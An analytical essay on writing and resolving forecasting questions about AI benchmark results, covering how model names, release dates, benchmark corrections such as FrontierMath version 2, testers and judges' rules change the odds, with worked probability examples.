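Epoch AI published a graph of benchmark gains and found that GPT-5 was roughly as large an advance on GPT-4 as GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. The clearest evidence is METR's time horizon, which Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* gives as nine seconds for GPT-3, five minutes for GPT-4 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5.

| Step | Months between releases | Gain in time horizon | Implied doubling time (months) |
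|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 34 | 36-fold | 6.6 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 29 | 25-fold | 6.2 |

The second gain is smaller because OpenAI took five months less to achieve it. At the earlier pace, 29 months would have produced a 21-fold gain, so progress per month was, if anything, slightly faster the second time.

The rest of the comparison is weaker, and Epoch AI calls its approach naive. It had to use different benchmarks for the two steps, because models had nearly maxed out the old ones before GPT-5 appeared. It looked for well-known tests on which the earlier model had struggled, which leaves room for a large gain in both cases. It measured gains in percentage points, although going from 90% to 95% may be harder than going from 50% to 55%. For three tests it had no scores for the original GPT-4 and used later, improved versions, so it probably underestimates those gains.

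Other analysts considered GPT-5 a small step. Wildeford called it incremental and exactly on trend. He had predicted a time horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes, with a 90% interval from 1.4 to 4.4 hours, and the measured value was well within that interval. In independent tests, GPT-5 scored below Claude Opus 4.1 on SWE-bench Verified, about the same as Google's and xAI's models on GPQA, and no higher than Grok 4 on either version of ARC-AGI then available. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) noted that several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's had not produced a very large jump, and lowered its estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%.

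The two camps mostly agree on the facts but compare GPT-5 with different baselines. It was far better than GPT-4 and slightly better than the models of the previous few months. On GPQA Diamond, OpenAI's o3 preview scored 87.7% in December 2024. Eight months later, GPT-5 pro scored less than a percentage point higher. One commenter under Mowshowitz's post compares the situation to the sorites paradox, in which no single grain of sand turns a pile into a heap. So many models now come out between major version numbers that each looks like a small change from the last.

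The recent baseline is the relevant one for forecasting which model will be first. GPT-5 could be the first to solve a benchmark only if o3, Claude Opus 4.1, Grok 4 and every other earlier model had failed to solve it. Most of its 25-fold gain over GPT-4 did not improve its chance of being first, because other models had already made that gain.

Much of the progress after August 2025 also came without a new major version number. On Epoch AI's capability index, GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-5.5 Pro reached 161.7 in April 2026, less than nine months after GPT-5. That gain of about 12 points is half the 24-point gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

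### Models that never appeared, and names nobody expected

Only two of the three models named in Metaculus' May 2024 plateau question were released. GPT-5 came out just over three weeks before the question closed on 31 August 2025. The model that the question called Claude 4 Opus was released in May 2025 as Claude Opus 4. Forecasters gave an 8.5% chance of a plateau with Gemini 2 Ultra, but Google never released a model by that name. It went from Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 2.5 Pro and then to Gemini 3.

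Claude 3.5 Opus may be a similar case. Mowshowitz quotes a guess that Anthropic trained it, found the improvement too small to justify the cost, and kept it for building other models. Developers' plans are not a reliable guide either. In February 2025 OpenAI planned to fold o3 into GPT-5, and the video commentary transcribed as *GPT 4.5* called o3 "never to be released", but OpenAI released it two months later.

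A developer can also start a new series. When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, the company said the model was such an advance that "we are resetting the counter back to 1" (Fortune, 2024). In 2026, Anthropic added the Fable and Mythos lines to its older Opus and Sonnet lines. A question about "Claude Opus 5" would not have covered Claude Fable 5, the first model to pass 85% on FrontierMath Tier 4.

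Wildeford thinks OpenAI should have called o1 GPT-5, since it came closest to the shifts that GPT-3 and GPT-4 had brought. Obsolete makes the same case for o3. If OpenAI had called the o3 preview GPT-5, the forecast "GPT-5 will be the first to solve it" would have come true for both GPQA Diamond and ARC-AGI-1 on the same day. The forecast was false for both only because OpenAI chose a different name.

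### One name, two models

OpenAI sold a different version of o3 from the preview that set those records. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported two scores for the preview on ARC-AGI-1, the higher one using 172 times as much computation as the lower. ARC Prize then tested the publicly released version in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

| Model | Setting | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
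|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, December 2024 | Lower compute | 75.7% |
| o3 preview, December 2024 | High compute | 87.5% |
| o3 as released, April 2025 | Low reasoning effort | 41% |
| o3 as released, April 2025 | Medium reasoning effort | 53% |

OpenAI confirmed that the released version was a different model from the preview, adapted for chat and for reading images, and that customers would get less computation per question. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, but hadn't trained the released version on it directly.

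The comparison isn't quite complete, because the released o3 at its highest effort answered only 37 of the 100 tasks before failing or timing out, and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize left that result off its leaderboard because the easier tasks tended to come back first, so the true figure was probably lower. Since even 82% is below 85%, a forecast that "o3 will pass 85% on ARC-AGI-1" was right for the preview but, on the evidence ARC Prize could collect, wrong for the released model.

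Older names are also ambiguous. "GPT-4" can mean the original model of March 2023, the June update or GPT-4 Turbo. Commenters under Mowshowitz's post complain that research papers often mix them up.

### Record-setters without a number

Some of the strongest results come from systems outside any numbered series. Google's AI co-mathematician is a set of programs built around Gemini 3.1 Pro. It explores several approaches in parallel, requires rounds of review, and gives the model mathematical tools. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that it solved 23 of 48 problems on FrontierMath Tier 4, or 48%, a record at the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 19%. Epoch AI staff entered the problems and collected the answers, and Google's developers saw neither.

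Three of the 23 were problems that no earlier system had solved. The difference between a model and a system would have mattered for a question about which Gemini generation would first reach 40%, because the underlying model had a generation number but reached less than half of the required score without the added software.

An OpenAI model from July 2025 had no public name. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's experimental model achieved gold at the International Math Olympiad*, it solved five of the six problems at that year's olympiad and earned 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. This model, OpenAI's best at mathematics, was not GPT-5, though many people might have assumed it was because GPT-5 was only weeks away. The Hans India's *OpenAI’s Experimental AI Matches Gold Medal Math Olympiad Performance, GPT-5 Launch Soon* quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI didn't plan to release a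 model with that level of ability "for many months".

### Which kinds of names solved the earlier benchmarks

Eight of the ten benchmarks in the table of first solvers have been solved. Sorting their first solvers by name gives a rough base rate for how often the obvious name is correct.

| Kind of name | Benchmarks and first solvers | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Headline number in an existing series | MMLU (GPT-4), ARC-AGI-3 (GPT-6 Astra) | 2 |
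| New product line | MATH (o1-preview and o1), GPQA Diamond and ARC-AGI-1 (o3 preview), FrontierMath Tier 4 (Claude Fable 5) | 4 |
| Tie between a point release and a new line | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 (GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5) | 1 |
| No generation name | ARC-AGI-2 (four competition teams) | 1 |

For the four benchmarks in the second row, nobody could have named the winning model when the benchmark was released, because that model's product line didn't exist yet. A forecaster who said "GPT-5" for FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 in November 2024 would have been partly right, if point releases count and a tie is enough.

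Two out of eight is 25%, or 30% with Laplace's rule. The effective sample is smaller than eight because one model accounts for two of the cases. The rate is higher for questions that take OpenAI's victory as given, as *P(N | C, R)* does. OpenAI was the sole winner on five benchmarks, and a model with a new GPT number won two of them, or 40%.

### Adding the name to the worked example

In the release calendar for the invented benchmark, the model released in month 22 had a 36.4% chance of being the first to pass, and the one released in month 28 had 31.2%. Now let the forecaster give a 50% chance that the developer puts its next headline number on the month-22 model, a 30% chance that it goes to the month-28 model, and a 20% chance that neither gets it. If the choice of name has nothing to do with how good the models are, the chance that the model with the headline number is first is

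$$0.5 \times 0.364 + 0.3 \times 0.312 \approx 0.28$$

This 28% is lower than the chance the third release alone had when the question ignored names. Adding the equally capable rival from the release calendar would cut it to about 14%. Even without a rival, a two-year deadline would cut it to 18%, because the model due in month 28 would come too late.

A question is more likely to resolve yes if it covers the whole generation. Counting the next release, six months later, as part of the generation raises the chance from 28% to 46%. If a question doesn't say whether point releases count, the probability can differ by 18 percentage points depending on how readers interpret the question.

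The weak step in this calculation is the assumption that names and abilities are independent. A developer knows its model's scores before it announces the name, and may save a big number for a big gain. Say that the month-22 model gets the headline number 70% of the time when it's the first to pass, and that the month-28 model gets it 50% of the time when it is. The developer can still give the number to each model 50% and 30% of the time overall, by using it less often on models that don't pass first. The chance is now

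$$0.7 \times 0.364 + 0.5 \times 0.312 \approx 0.41$$

The answer has risen from 28% to 41%, even though the trend, the calendar and the overall odds for the name are unchanged. Those same inputs allow any answer from 0% to 66%. The answer is 66% if the developer puts the number on the winning model whenever the overall odds allow, and 0% if it always puts the number on a different model.

OpenAI's record is mixed. GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra each solved a benchmark that earlier models had failed, so those major version numbers coincided with large gains. But the models behind the large gains of late 2024 were named o1 and o3, and the model named GPT-5 was on trend. Wildeford guesses that OpenAI stopped waiting for a leap because the pressure to release a GPT-5 had become too great. If so, a long wait for a number might make the model that gets it less likely to be exceptional. A positive link between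 major version numbers and large gains still seems more likely than none, since a company has obvious reasons to give its best name to its best product. A forecaster might reasonably use a figure in the thirties for the example.

### What to ask about instead

The simplest replacement for a generation name is a release date. Metaculus' question on the highest scores before September 2026 covers four benchmarks and names no model, so any developer's system could set the score. In the worked example, there is a 36% chance that the first pass will come from a model released after month 16 and no later than month 22, and forecasters don't have to guess what that model will be called. The drawback is that a question about dates doesn't show which developer will be ahead.

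Training compute has become a poor way to define a generation, though it looks more scientific and was what the names stood for under the old rule. Epoch AI estimates that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models, including o3, used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Over the same period, the compute used in the largest runs grew fivefold a year, or more than fiftyfold in total. A forecaster who expected no model to solve GPQA until one had 100 times GPT-4's compute would have been wrong.

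Compute is also hard to determine. If a developer uses a large model to write training material for a smaller one, it's unclear whether the large model's compute counts towards the smaller one's total. Outsiders also get the figures wrong. Anthropic told Interconnects that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26-operation model. Manifold's GPQA market used that level as one of its tests for a next-generation model.

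A level on a capability index avoids both problems. On the invented benchmark, a score of 85% corresponds to a model about 24 points above today's best on Epoch AI's index. The first model 30 points above today's best should score about 90%, whatever its name and whenever it comes out. An index level is therefore a good way to estimate how hard a benchmark is, separately from how fast AI is improving.

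Epoch AI's scores are too imprecise to pick a winner. GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7 (uncertainty range 159.0 to 164.9), and Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5 (159.3 to 165.8). A question about which model would first reach 162 would have resolved in Anthropic's favor on a difference of less than a point. Epoch AI also estimates all the scores together, so new test results can change a model's score after the model is released.

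For most purposes, the best wording specifies a developer and a date, such as "Will OpenAI's best public model on 31 December 2027 score at least 85%?" This drops the generation name but still tracks how one company is doing, which is usually what people care about. "Best" can mean the model with the highest score on the benchmark. The table compares the wordings on the worked example, with no rival.

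| Question | Chance of Yes |
|---|---|
| Will the model with the next headline number be the first to pass? | 28% |
| Will that model or the release after it be the first to pass? | 46% |
| Will the first model to pass come out after month 16 and by month 22? | 36% |
| Will the developer's best public model at the end of month 24 pass? | 57% |

The last wording is sensitive to short delays, since the 57% chance drops to 20% if the month-22 release slips to month 26. It helps to ask also about the end of month 30, when the chance is 88% whether or not the release slipped. A forecaster who is wrong about the delay but right about the trend will then do badly on the earlier date and well on the later one. A question writer who wants to know which developer will be first can ask that separately.

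### What a named question can still test

A generation name causes forecasters little trouble once it refers to a particular model. By mid-July 2025, OpenAI had said that GPT-5 was coming soon, and Altman had said publicly that it wouldn't match the olympiad model. A question about GPT-5's FrontierMath score was then mostly about one nearly finished product. The remaining uncertainty was about its ability, the version tested and the effort put into elicitation, all of which are worth forecasting.

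Questions that name a future model can also test beliefs about how a company names its models. For example, "How many index points will GPT-7 gain over the best model publicly available the day before its release?" directly tests whether OpenAI reserves major version numbers for large gains. The Metaculus plateau question could have tested this too, but it opened four months before o1 came out. Forecasters who gave GPT-5 a 3% chance of marking a plateau could reasonably have been picturing a jump from GPT-4 with no models in between. Stating the baseline model in the question would have removed the ambiguity.

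Some predictions mention a generation without being about a particular one. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in the *Yann LeCun* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast that no text explains certain facts about the physical world, such as that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. He said a machine trained only on text would therefore never learn them, not even a "GPT-5000", by which he meant any future generation. In the terms of the opening formula, LeCun was putting *P(C)* at zero for all models trained only on text, so release dates and product names don't affect his prediction.

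A claim of that kind is easy to refute and almost impossible to confirm. One text-only model that had clearly learned the fact would refute it, whatever the model's number, but if GPT-5 failed, GPT-6 and thousands of others would still have to be tested. People would instead argue about whether a model had learned the fact or only repeated a description of it, and whether a model that also trains on images still belongs to the class.

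## How such questions are resolved

The last factor in the opening formula, *P(J | C, R, N)*, is the chance that a judge accepts a passing score. The judge has to decide which systems are eligible, which benchmark version applies, whose test result counts and whether it appeared in time. Question writers set different rules on these points, or forget to set any, so two questions about the same model can resolve in opposite ways.

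### Which system counts

Two markets on GPT-5's release defined the model differently. One is Manifold's *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model*, and Struct preserves the rules of the other.

| Point at issue | Market recorded by Struct | Manifold market |
|---|---|---|
| A successor with another name | Counts if people recognise it as a step like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 | Counts only if OpenAI makes clear that it is the model everyone expected to be called GPT-5 |
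| GPT-4.5 | Doesn't count | No specific rule |
| Access | An open beta or open waitlist is enough, a closed beta isn't | Broad release, free or at a reasonable price such as a Plus subscription |
| Changes to the rules | None mentioned | The writer may update them to fit the spirit of the question |

The differences didn't matter because OpenAI gave the model the expected name and released it widely. If OpenAI had called it o4, traders in the market recorded by Struct would have had to argue about public recognition, while a brief statement from OpenAI could have settled the Manifold market.

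The access rules would have affected which date counted as GPT-6 Astra's release. The limited launch on 3 September 2026 satisfies neither rule. The release to Pro subscribers a day later probably satisfies a rule about general availability, since anyone can subscribe, but a trader could object that Pro isn't "a reasonable cost like through a GPT plus membership". Under that wording, the release date might have been as late as October, when OpenAI extended access to every tier.

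For benchmark questions, the main issue is what help a model may have. AI Digest's 2026 survey question on FrontierMath Tier 4, which Manifold copied along with its rules, allows tools, added software and extra computation while the system works on an answer. But the system can't have a systematic advantage over the human mathematicians, such as internet access that they lacked, and it can't cost more than paying people to do equally well.

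The cost limit depends on the score. Suppose a test has ten problems, and paying mathematicians to solve them would cost $1,000 for the easiest, $2,000 for the next and so on up to $10,000. If the system solves six, the judge adds up the costs of the six cheapest, which come to $21,000. Each of the four unsolved problems then adds $6,000, the highest cost among those six, because people would also spend money on problems they failed to solve. The system may spend up to $45,000, whichever six problems it solved. The rule is fair, but someone has to estimate what each problem would cost a human to solve, including problems that no human in the comparison solved.

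A question tied to Epoch AI's standard settings is easier to check and much stricter. Those settings stop a model after a million tokens, the small pieces of text it reads and writes. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) notes that Google's AI co-mathematician scored 48% on Tier 4 without the computing limits applied to other models. That result could count under AI Digest's rules if it cost less than the human equivalent, but it could not count for a question that requires the standard settings.

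AI Digest also rejects pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of a system's *k* attempts is right. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* shows how pooling results can change an answer. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of 48 problems (31%) in one run, while all models combined had solved 17 (35%) across all runs. The question "Can AI solve a third of Tier 4?" would have resolved No on the single run and Yes on the pooled count.

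A score can also be rejected for contamination, which means the model saw test problems during training. This is a concern for FrontierMath because OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 core problems, as Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges. OpenAI also had the solutions to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems, while Epoch AI held back the other 20. If OpenAI's models had memorised solutions, they should do better on the 28. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 25% on those problems and 55% on the ones held back. The samples are small, but this comparison gives a judge no grounds to disqualify the score.

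### The FrontierMath corrections

Before 2026, forecasters had little reason to worry about errors in FrontierMath, because its creators estimated that only about 1 problem in 20 needed correction. A trader on a Manifold market with an 85% threshold calculated from this that a model would need about 90% accuracy on the sound problems, which is hard but possible.

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed that most of the flags were valid and promised new scores after a human review. It released version 2 on 12 June. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 123 corrected and 5 removed problems in Tiers 1–3, and 12 corrected and 7 removed in Tier 4. In total, 147 of the original 350 problems were corrected or removed, or 42%, more than eight times an earlier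 estimate of the error rate.

Scores rose sharply for models that hadn't changed. The GPT-5.5 figures come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* and from results OpenAI later published with GPT-5.6 Sol. The version 2 scores for GPT-5.5 Pro come from Digital Applied, which took them from a secondary leaderboard.

| Model | Part of the test | Original version | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Tiers 1–3 | 51.7% | 85.3% |
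| GPT-5.5 | Tier 4 | 35.4% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52.4% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Tier 4 | 39.6% | 78.0% |

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) confirms that scores were "higher across the board" and that the ranking of models stayed similar, though it gives scores only for Claude Fable 5. Digital Applied concludes that the old version had been marking correct answers wrong. That probably explains most of the increase, but it can't explain all of it. Leaving out the public examples, Tier 4 had 48 problems before the update and 41 after, so GPT-5.5 Pro went from 19 right answers to 32, a gain of 13. Epoch AI had corrected only 12 problems, so at least one extra right answer came from a problem that hadn't changed, through luck or a difference in how the testers ran the model.

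After the audit, the old 85% threshold also looks unreachable. In Tiers 1–3, only 172 of the 300 original problems were sound, so if every error made a correct solver lose the point, the highest possible score on the original answers was 57%. The true maximum may have been a little higher, since a correct solution to a flawed problem can still match the answer key. GPT-5.5 Pro's 52.4% was probably close to that maximum, though it looked middling in April.

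The update barely changed the ranking, so it usually would not have changed the answer to a question about which model leads FrontierMath, but it could have changed the answer to one about when a model reaches a fixed score.

A benchmark can also change in smaller ways without getting a new version number. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch AI raised the token limit tenfold in November 2025 and fixed two Tier 4 problems in January 2026. Epoch AI could regrade old answers to one problem because the error was in its grading program, but had to rerun the stronger models on the other because the problem itself was wrong. Each problem was worth about two percentage points. Gabor, in *Every Benchmark is Broken*, recommends fine-grained version control because new versions of benchmarks often contain entirely new tasks, so they can't serve as corrected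 copies of the old ones.

### How three questions handled the new version

Under a clause in AI Digest's question, if Epoch AI releases an updated Tier 4 "with comparable difficulty", the updated set determines the answer. Version 2 almost certainly qualifies, because most of its problems are the old ones with the mistakes removed. Someone could still argue that the difficulty isn't comparable because scores doubled, so the clause would have been safer if it had mentioned corrections.

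The clause greatly affects the answer. The highest score on the original Tier 4 was 48%, by the AI co-mathematician. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which copies its figures from Epoch AI's data, reports that GPT-6.1 Sol scored 100% on version 2 in a run that Epoch AI began on 29 September. The question will resolve in its top range, 90% or more, unless the judge finds an unfair advantage in all the leading results.

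The rules are less helpful in Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >80% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?*. They allow only "the original FrontierMath benchmark", even if new tiers or problems are added later, and in February 2026 the market's creator clarified that this meant Tiers 1–3. This excludes additions such as Tier 4 but doesn't address corrections. GPT-5.5 Pro scores well above 80% on the corrected problems and far below 80% on the uncorrected ones, so the outcome depends on whether the corrected benchmark counts as the original.

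A trader had raised a similar point on another Manifold market, suggesting that the fair reading was the original benchmark apart from small tweaks and corrections. The creator agreed to use the original. Each of Epoch AI's corrections may have been small, but there were 123 of them in Tiers 1–3. Counting the corrected version still seems better. The clause was meant to stop harder problems from changing the test, and wrong answer keys make the benchmark a worse measure of mathematical ability, which is the subject of the market.

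Metaculus annulled only the Tier 4 part of its question on the highest scores before September 2026. It resolved the other three parts at 91 for ARC-AGI-2, 87.4 for OSWorld Verified (a test of computer use), and 81.9 for the Vals Index. Metaculus gives no reason for the annulment on the question page, so the case can't be used as a precedent for how the platform treats a new version of a benchmark.

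### Who ran the test

Developers and outside testers can get very different scores for the same model. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* compares the 32% that OpenAI reported for o3-mini at its high reasoning setting with the 11% that Epoch AI measured. Epoch AI offers three possible reasons for such gaps: OpenAI may have used better software around the model, it may have allowed more computation, or the scores may differ because OpenAI used a set of 180 problems and Epoch AI a later set of 290.

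A question that accepts any credible report will tend to resolve on the developer's figure, because it is usually higher. Traders on one Manifold market about the best FrontierMath score in 2025 disagreed over whether the developer's figure should count. One found nothing in AI Digest's criteria to exclude OpenAI's 32% and worried that the market would have to reopen if AI Digest rejected that score. Another saw no reason to trust companies' internal numbers. The creator of a related Manifold market was still unsure in November 2025 whether to use Epoch AI's run or the highest reported score.

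Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4* accepted only the results in the Tier 4 section of Epoch AI's page, with one attempt per problem. Its resolution therefore depended on Epoch AI's tests running smoothly. Epoch AI marked 3 of Gemini 3 Pro's 48 Tier 4 answers as wrong because the connection to Google's service kept failing. The model scored 19%, and would have scored 25% if those three answers had been right. Connection errors affected 8 of the 48 answers for Grok 4.

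Epoch AI staff obtained GPT-5.2 Pro's record score of 31% by running the test by hand on the ChatGPT website, after their usual software repeatedly timed out. That score would count under a rule that names Epoch AI as the tester. If the rule also required Epoch AI's usual software, the record would have stayed at 19% until somebody fixed the timeouts.

### What has to happen by the deadline

A model's release, its testing and the publication of its score can fall on different sides of a question's deadline. LLM Reference lists a Tier 4 run of GPT-6 Astra that began on 30 August 2026 and scored 97.6%, while OpenAI announced the model and its score on 3 September. For a question closing on 31 August, Astra was tested in time, but it was not yet on sale and its score was not yet public.

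Which model was first can also depend on whether a question uses the date a model was released or the date its score was published. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and it scores 85.3% on the corrected Tiers 1–3. Nobody could know that until the corrected test existed in June, by which time Claude Fable 5 was also above 85%. The GPT-5.5 models are clearly first by release date, but the result is close to a tie by publication date.

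The Manifold market with the 80% threshold counts scores reported before midnight Pacific Time on 1 January 2027. This deadline is simple to check, but in practice it excludes a model released in late December unless somebody tests it within days. AI Digest lets its judge include a model released in 2026 but tested after that year, provided the test doesn't benefit from software that didn't exist in 2026. This rule is closer to what forecasters were asked to predict, but it makes resolution slower and less certain.

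### Who decides, and by the letter or the spirit

Metaculus staff resolve the questions on that site. Metaculus has "sole discretion" over the final resolution of every competition question, and its *Question Writing* tells question authors not to give that power to themselves or other users. Under the same guide, staff reject most questions that would take them more than about 15 minutes to resolve. AI Digest's comparison of human and machine costs would be hard to complete in that time. AI Digest names Eli Lifland as the final judge. On many Manifold markets, including the 80% market, the creator decides. The creator of the 80% market promises to use discretion about which results are valid.

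Strict wording protects forecasters from a biased or careless judge, because they can estimate the chance that the rules as written produce a Yes and ignore what anybody hoped the question would mean. *Systematizing Epistemics* compares this with accounting. Companies put pressure on their accountants, so the profession writes detailed rules in advance and leaves less to individual judgment. Mistakes then come from bad rules instead of bad decisions, and a bad rule affects every case at once. By contrast, a legislature that trusts its judges can leave parts of a law open for courts to interpret.

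Judging by the spirit of a question works better when something happens that the writer didn't foresee. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether a restaurant would regularly sell a cultured animal product for under $100 by the end of 2021. When the bet came due, it was unclear what "restaurant", "regularly" and "sell" meant, so the two sides needed an arbiter. They could not reasonably have drafted terms that covered every case.

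The intention behind a question is hard to trade on. A trader who notices that the wording doesn't match the intention has a reason to keep quiet, as a commenter explains in Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*. If the trader asks for clarification, everyone sees the answer, and someone else may profit from it first.

The best compromise is to follow clear wording even when the result is awkward, and to consider the question's purpose only where the wording is ambiguous or doesn't cover the case. Under that rule, GPT-4.5 could never have counted as GPT-5 in the market Struct recorded, whatever OpenAI had once planned to call it. The question's purpose would guide the ruling in the Manifold market on the original FrontierMath, because the wording there doesn't cover corrections. If a judge had ruled on version 2 on the day of the May notice, before anyone knew the new scores,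 traders on both sides would have had less reason to suspect favouritism.

### Pricing the risk

Suppose a forecaster sees a 70% chance that a model is capable of passing by the deadline. Given that, there is a 90% chance that somebody publishes an eligible test in time, and given both, a 95% chance that the judge accepts it. The chance of a Yes is

$$0.70 \times 0.90 \times 0.95 \approx 0.60$$

The other 40% is made up of a 30% chance that the model isn't good enough, a 7% chance that it is good enough but doesn't get an eligible test, and a 3% chance that the judge rejects its score. A forecaster who considers only capability would give an estimate 10 percentage points too high.

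The last two factors together come to about 0.86, which is *P(J | C, R, N)* in this example. In the worked example of the invented benchmark, the developer's best public model at the end of month 24 had a 57% chance of passing. Multiplying by 0.86 lowers that to 49%.

A judge could also wrongly accept a contaminated or lucky score from a model that isn't good enough. If the chance of that is 5% whenever no capable model exists, it adds 1.5 percentage points, bringing the total to 61%.

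The 95% should depend on the expected margin. Disputes about the test software or a few bad problems could change the outcome if a model scores 86% against a threshold of 85%, but not if it scores 98%. A forecaster who expects a narrow pass should use a lower figure, and one who expects a jump like Astra's on ARC-AGI-3 can use a higher one, provided the rules accept the harness. The risk is also shared between questions. Version 2 affected every open FrontierMath threshold question on the same day, so answering ten of them doesn't average out the risk.

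### What annulment does to scores and incentives

If a judge annuls a question when a model was about to pass, no forecaster is scored on it. A forecaster who had said 90% would have received an excellent Brier score of 0.01, and one who had said 10% would have received a poor 0.81. Accurate forecasts on annulled questions go unrewarded, so a forecaster who expects many annulments has less reason to study the details.

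It can also change which probability is best to enter. Metaculus bases its scores on the log score, the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Like the Brier score, it normally rewards forecasters for stating what they believe, as Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains. With annulment, however, only the surviving cases affect the average. Let *q* be the chance that the true answer is Yes, *a*_Y the chance of annulment when it is Yes, and *a*_N the chance when it is No. The best forecast is then

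$$p^* = \frac{q(1-a_Y)}{q(1-a_Y) + (1-q)(1-a_N)}$$

If the two annulment rates are equal, the best forecast is still *q*. But they may differ, for instance because high scores can prompt testers to re-examine a benchmark, which would make annulment more likely after a pass. If *q* is 50% and the judge annuls 40% of the Yes cases but only 10% of the No cases, the best forecast is 0.30/0.75, or 40%. A reader who takes that 40% as the forecasters' view of AI progress will think they are more pessimistic than they are.

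The same formula gives the fair price in a market that returns every stake after an annulment. In such a market, the losing side also has a motive to ask for annulment. Some commenters in Manifold's debate on annulment treat a trader's demand for it as a sign that the market shouldn't be annulled, and expect people to ask about unclear rules before they trade. That is a sound defence against lobbying, but it requires traders to reveal what they have noticed. One commenter instead suggests resolving a disputed market to a percentage, so that traders on each side keep part of their gains. This works better when two readings of the rules are both reasonable than when nobody ran the test.

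### Rewriting a bad question

Almost every part of the question "Will GPT-7 be the first AI to solve FrontierMath Erdős by the end of 2027?" could cause a dispute. FrontierMath Erdős is Epoch AI's set of 68 conjectures.

| Original wording | What could go wrong | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| "GPT-7" | OpenAI may skip the name or give it to several models | Any model that OpenAI sells to the public by the deadline |
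| "be the first" | A rival can settle the question without any news about OpenAI | A separate question with an option for each developer, one for "another" and one for "none" |
| "AI" | People may pool attempts or add costly software | One run under Epoch AI's official limits |
| "solve" | Some of the conjectures may be out of reach for decades | A score of at least 50% |
| "FrontierMath Erdős" | Epoch AI may correct, withdraw or exclude problems | A rule for each kind of change |
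| "by the end of 2027" | The release and the score may fall on different sides of the date | Release by 31 December, score by 31 January |
| Nothing about a tester or judge | Two scores may conflict | A preferred tester, a fallback and a named judge |

The rewritten question is longer, but a forecaster can answer it without guessing what its author meant:

The question "Will any OpenAI model available to the public on 31 December 2027 score at least 50% on FrontierMath Erdős?" covers every OpenAI model, whatever its name, that any adult in the United States can use or buy access to by 23:59 UTC on that date. A model's score is the share of problems it solves in one run, with one attempt per problem, under Epoch AI's official rules at the time of the run. A named judge uses Epoch AI's published score. If Epoch AI has published none for an eligible model by 31 January 2028, OpenAI's own score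 for that model counts, provided the run followed the same rules. The question resolves No if no eligible score reaches 50% by then. If Epoch AI corrects a problem, the corrected version counts. Problems that Epoch AI withdraws, or excludes because somebody solved them before the model's training data ended, are removed from the total, and new problems aren't added. The judge will annul the question only if fewer than 40 problems remain. The judge decides any case these rules don't cover, with the aim of measuring the mathematical ability of models that OpenAI sells, and publishes each ruling immediately.

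The most debatable choice is to resolve the question as No, rather than annul it, when a score is missing. Developers have more reason to leave out a low score than a high one, so annulment would remove more failures than successes and push the best forecast above the true chance of success. Resolving as No does count a capable but untested model as a failure, which might seem unfair, but forecasters can include this risk in their estimates, and the extra month and the fallback to OpenAI's own score keep it small.

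The minimum of 40 problems is arbitrary. The problems that remain will probably be harder on average than the original 68, so a score of 50% on them is not equivalent to 50% on the full set. Counting all 68 would keep the target constant but could give a model credit for repeating published proofs.

If a model has a 70% chance of being capable of solving the benchmark, the new wording would raise the chance of Yes from 60% to 67%, assuming it raises the chance of an eligible test from 90% to 97% and the chance of acceptance from 95% to 99%. Most of the remaining risk is that neither Epoch AI nor OpenAI runs the benchmark on the right model in time, which no wording can prevent.

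## How accurate past forecasts have been

Since 2021, four groups have collected forecasts of AI test results and compared them with what happened. Nearly all their AI questions asked for the best score by a certain date, or the year of an event, and a model from any company could count. The results therefore show how well people estimate *P(C)*, the chance that somebody has a capable enough model in time, but provide almost no evidence about the other three factors.

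### MATH and MMLU, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group had created the MATH benchmark, set up a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Forecasters predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in each of the next four years, with a $5,000 prize pool per benchmark. The best MATH score at the time was 6.9%.

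*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares the first year's forecasts with the results. On MATH, forecasters predicted a best score of 12.7%, and the actual best was 50.3%. They had expected scores to pass 50% in 2025, three years later than they did. On MMLU, they predicted 57.1%, and the actual best was about 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. Progress was also somewhat faster than predicted on a video benchmark, but somewhat slower on a test of whether image classifiers resist deliberate tampering.

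The MATH record came from Google's Minerva model, whose results appeared on the day of the deadline. A day earlier, the best score was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too optimistic. When scores jump like this, one result is weak evidence of whether a forecaster's general view of progress was right.

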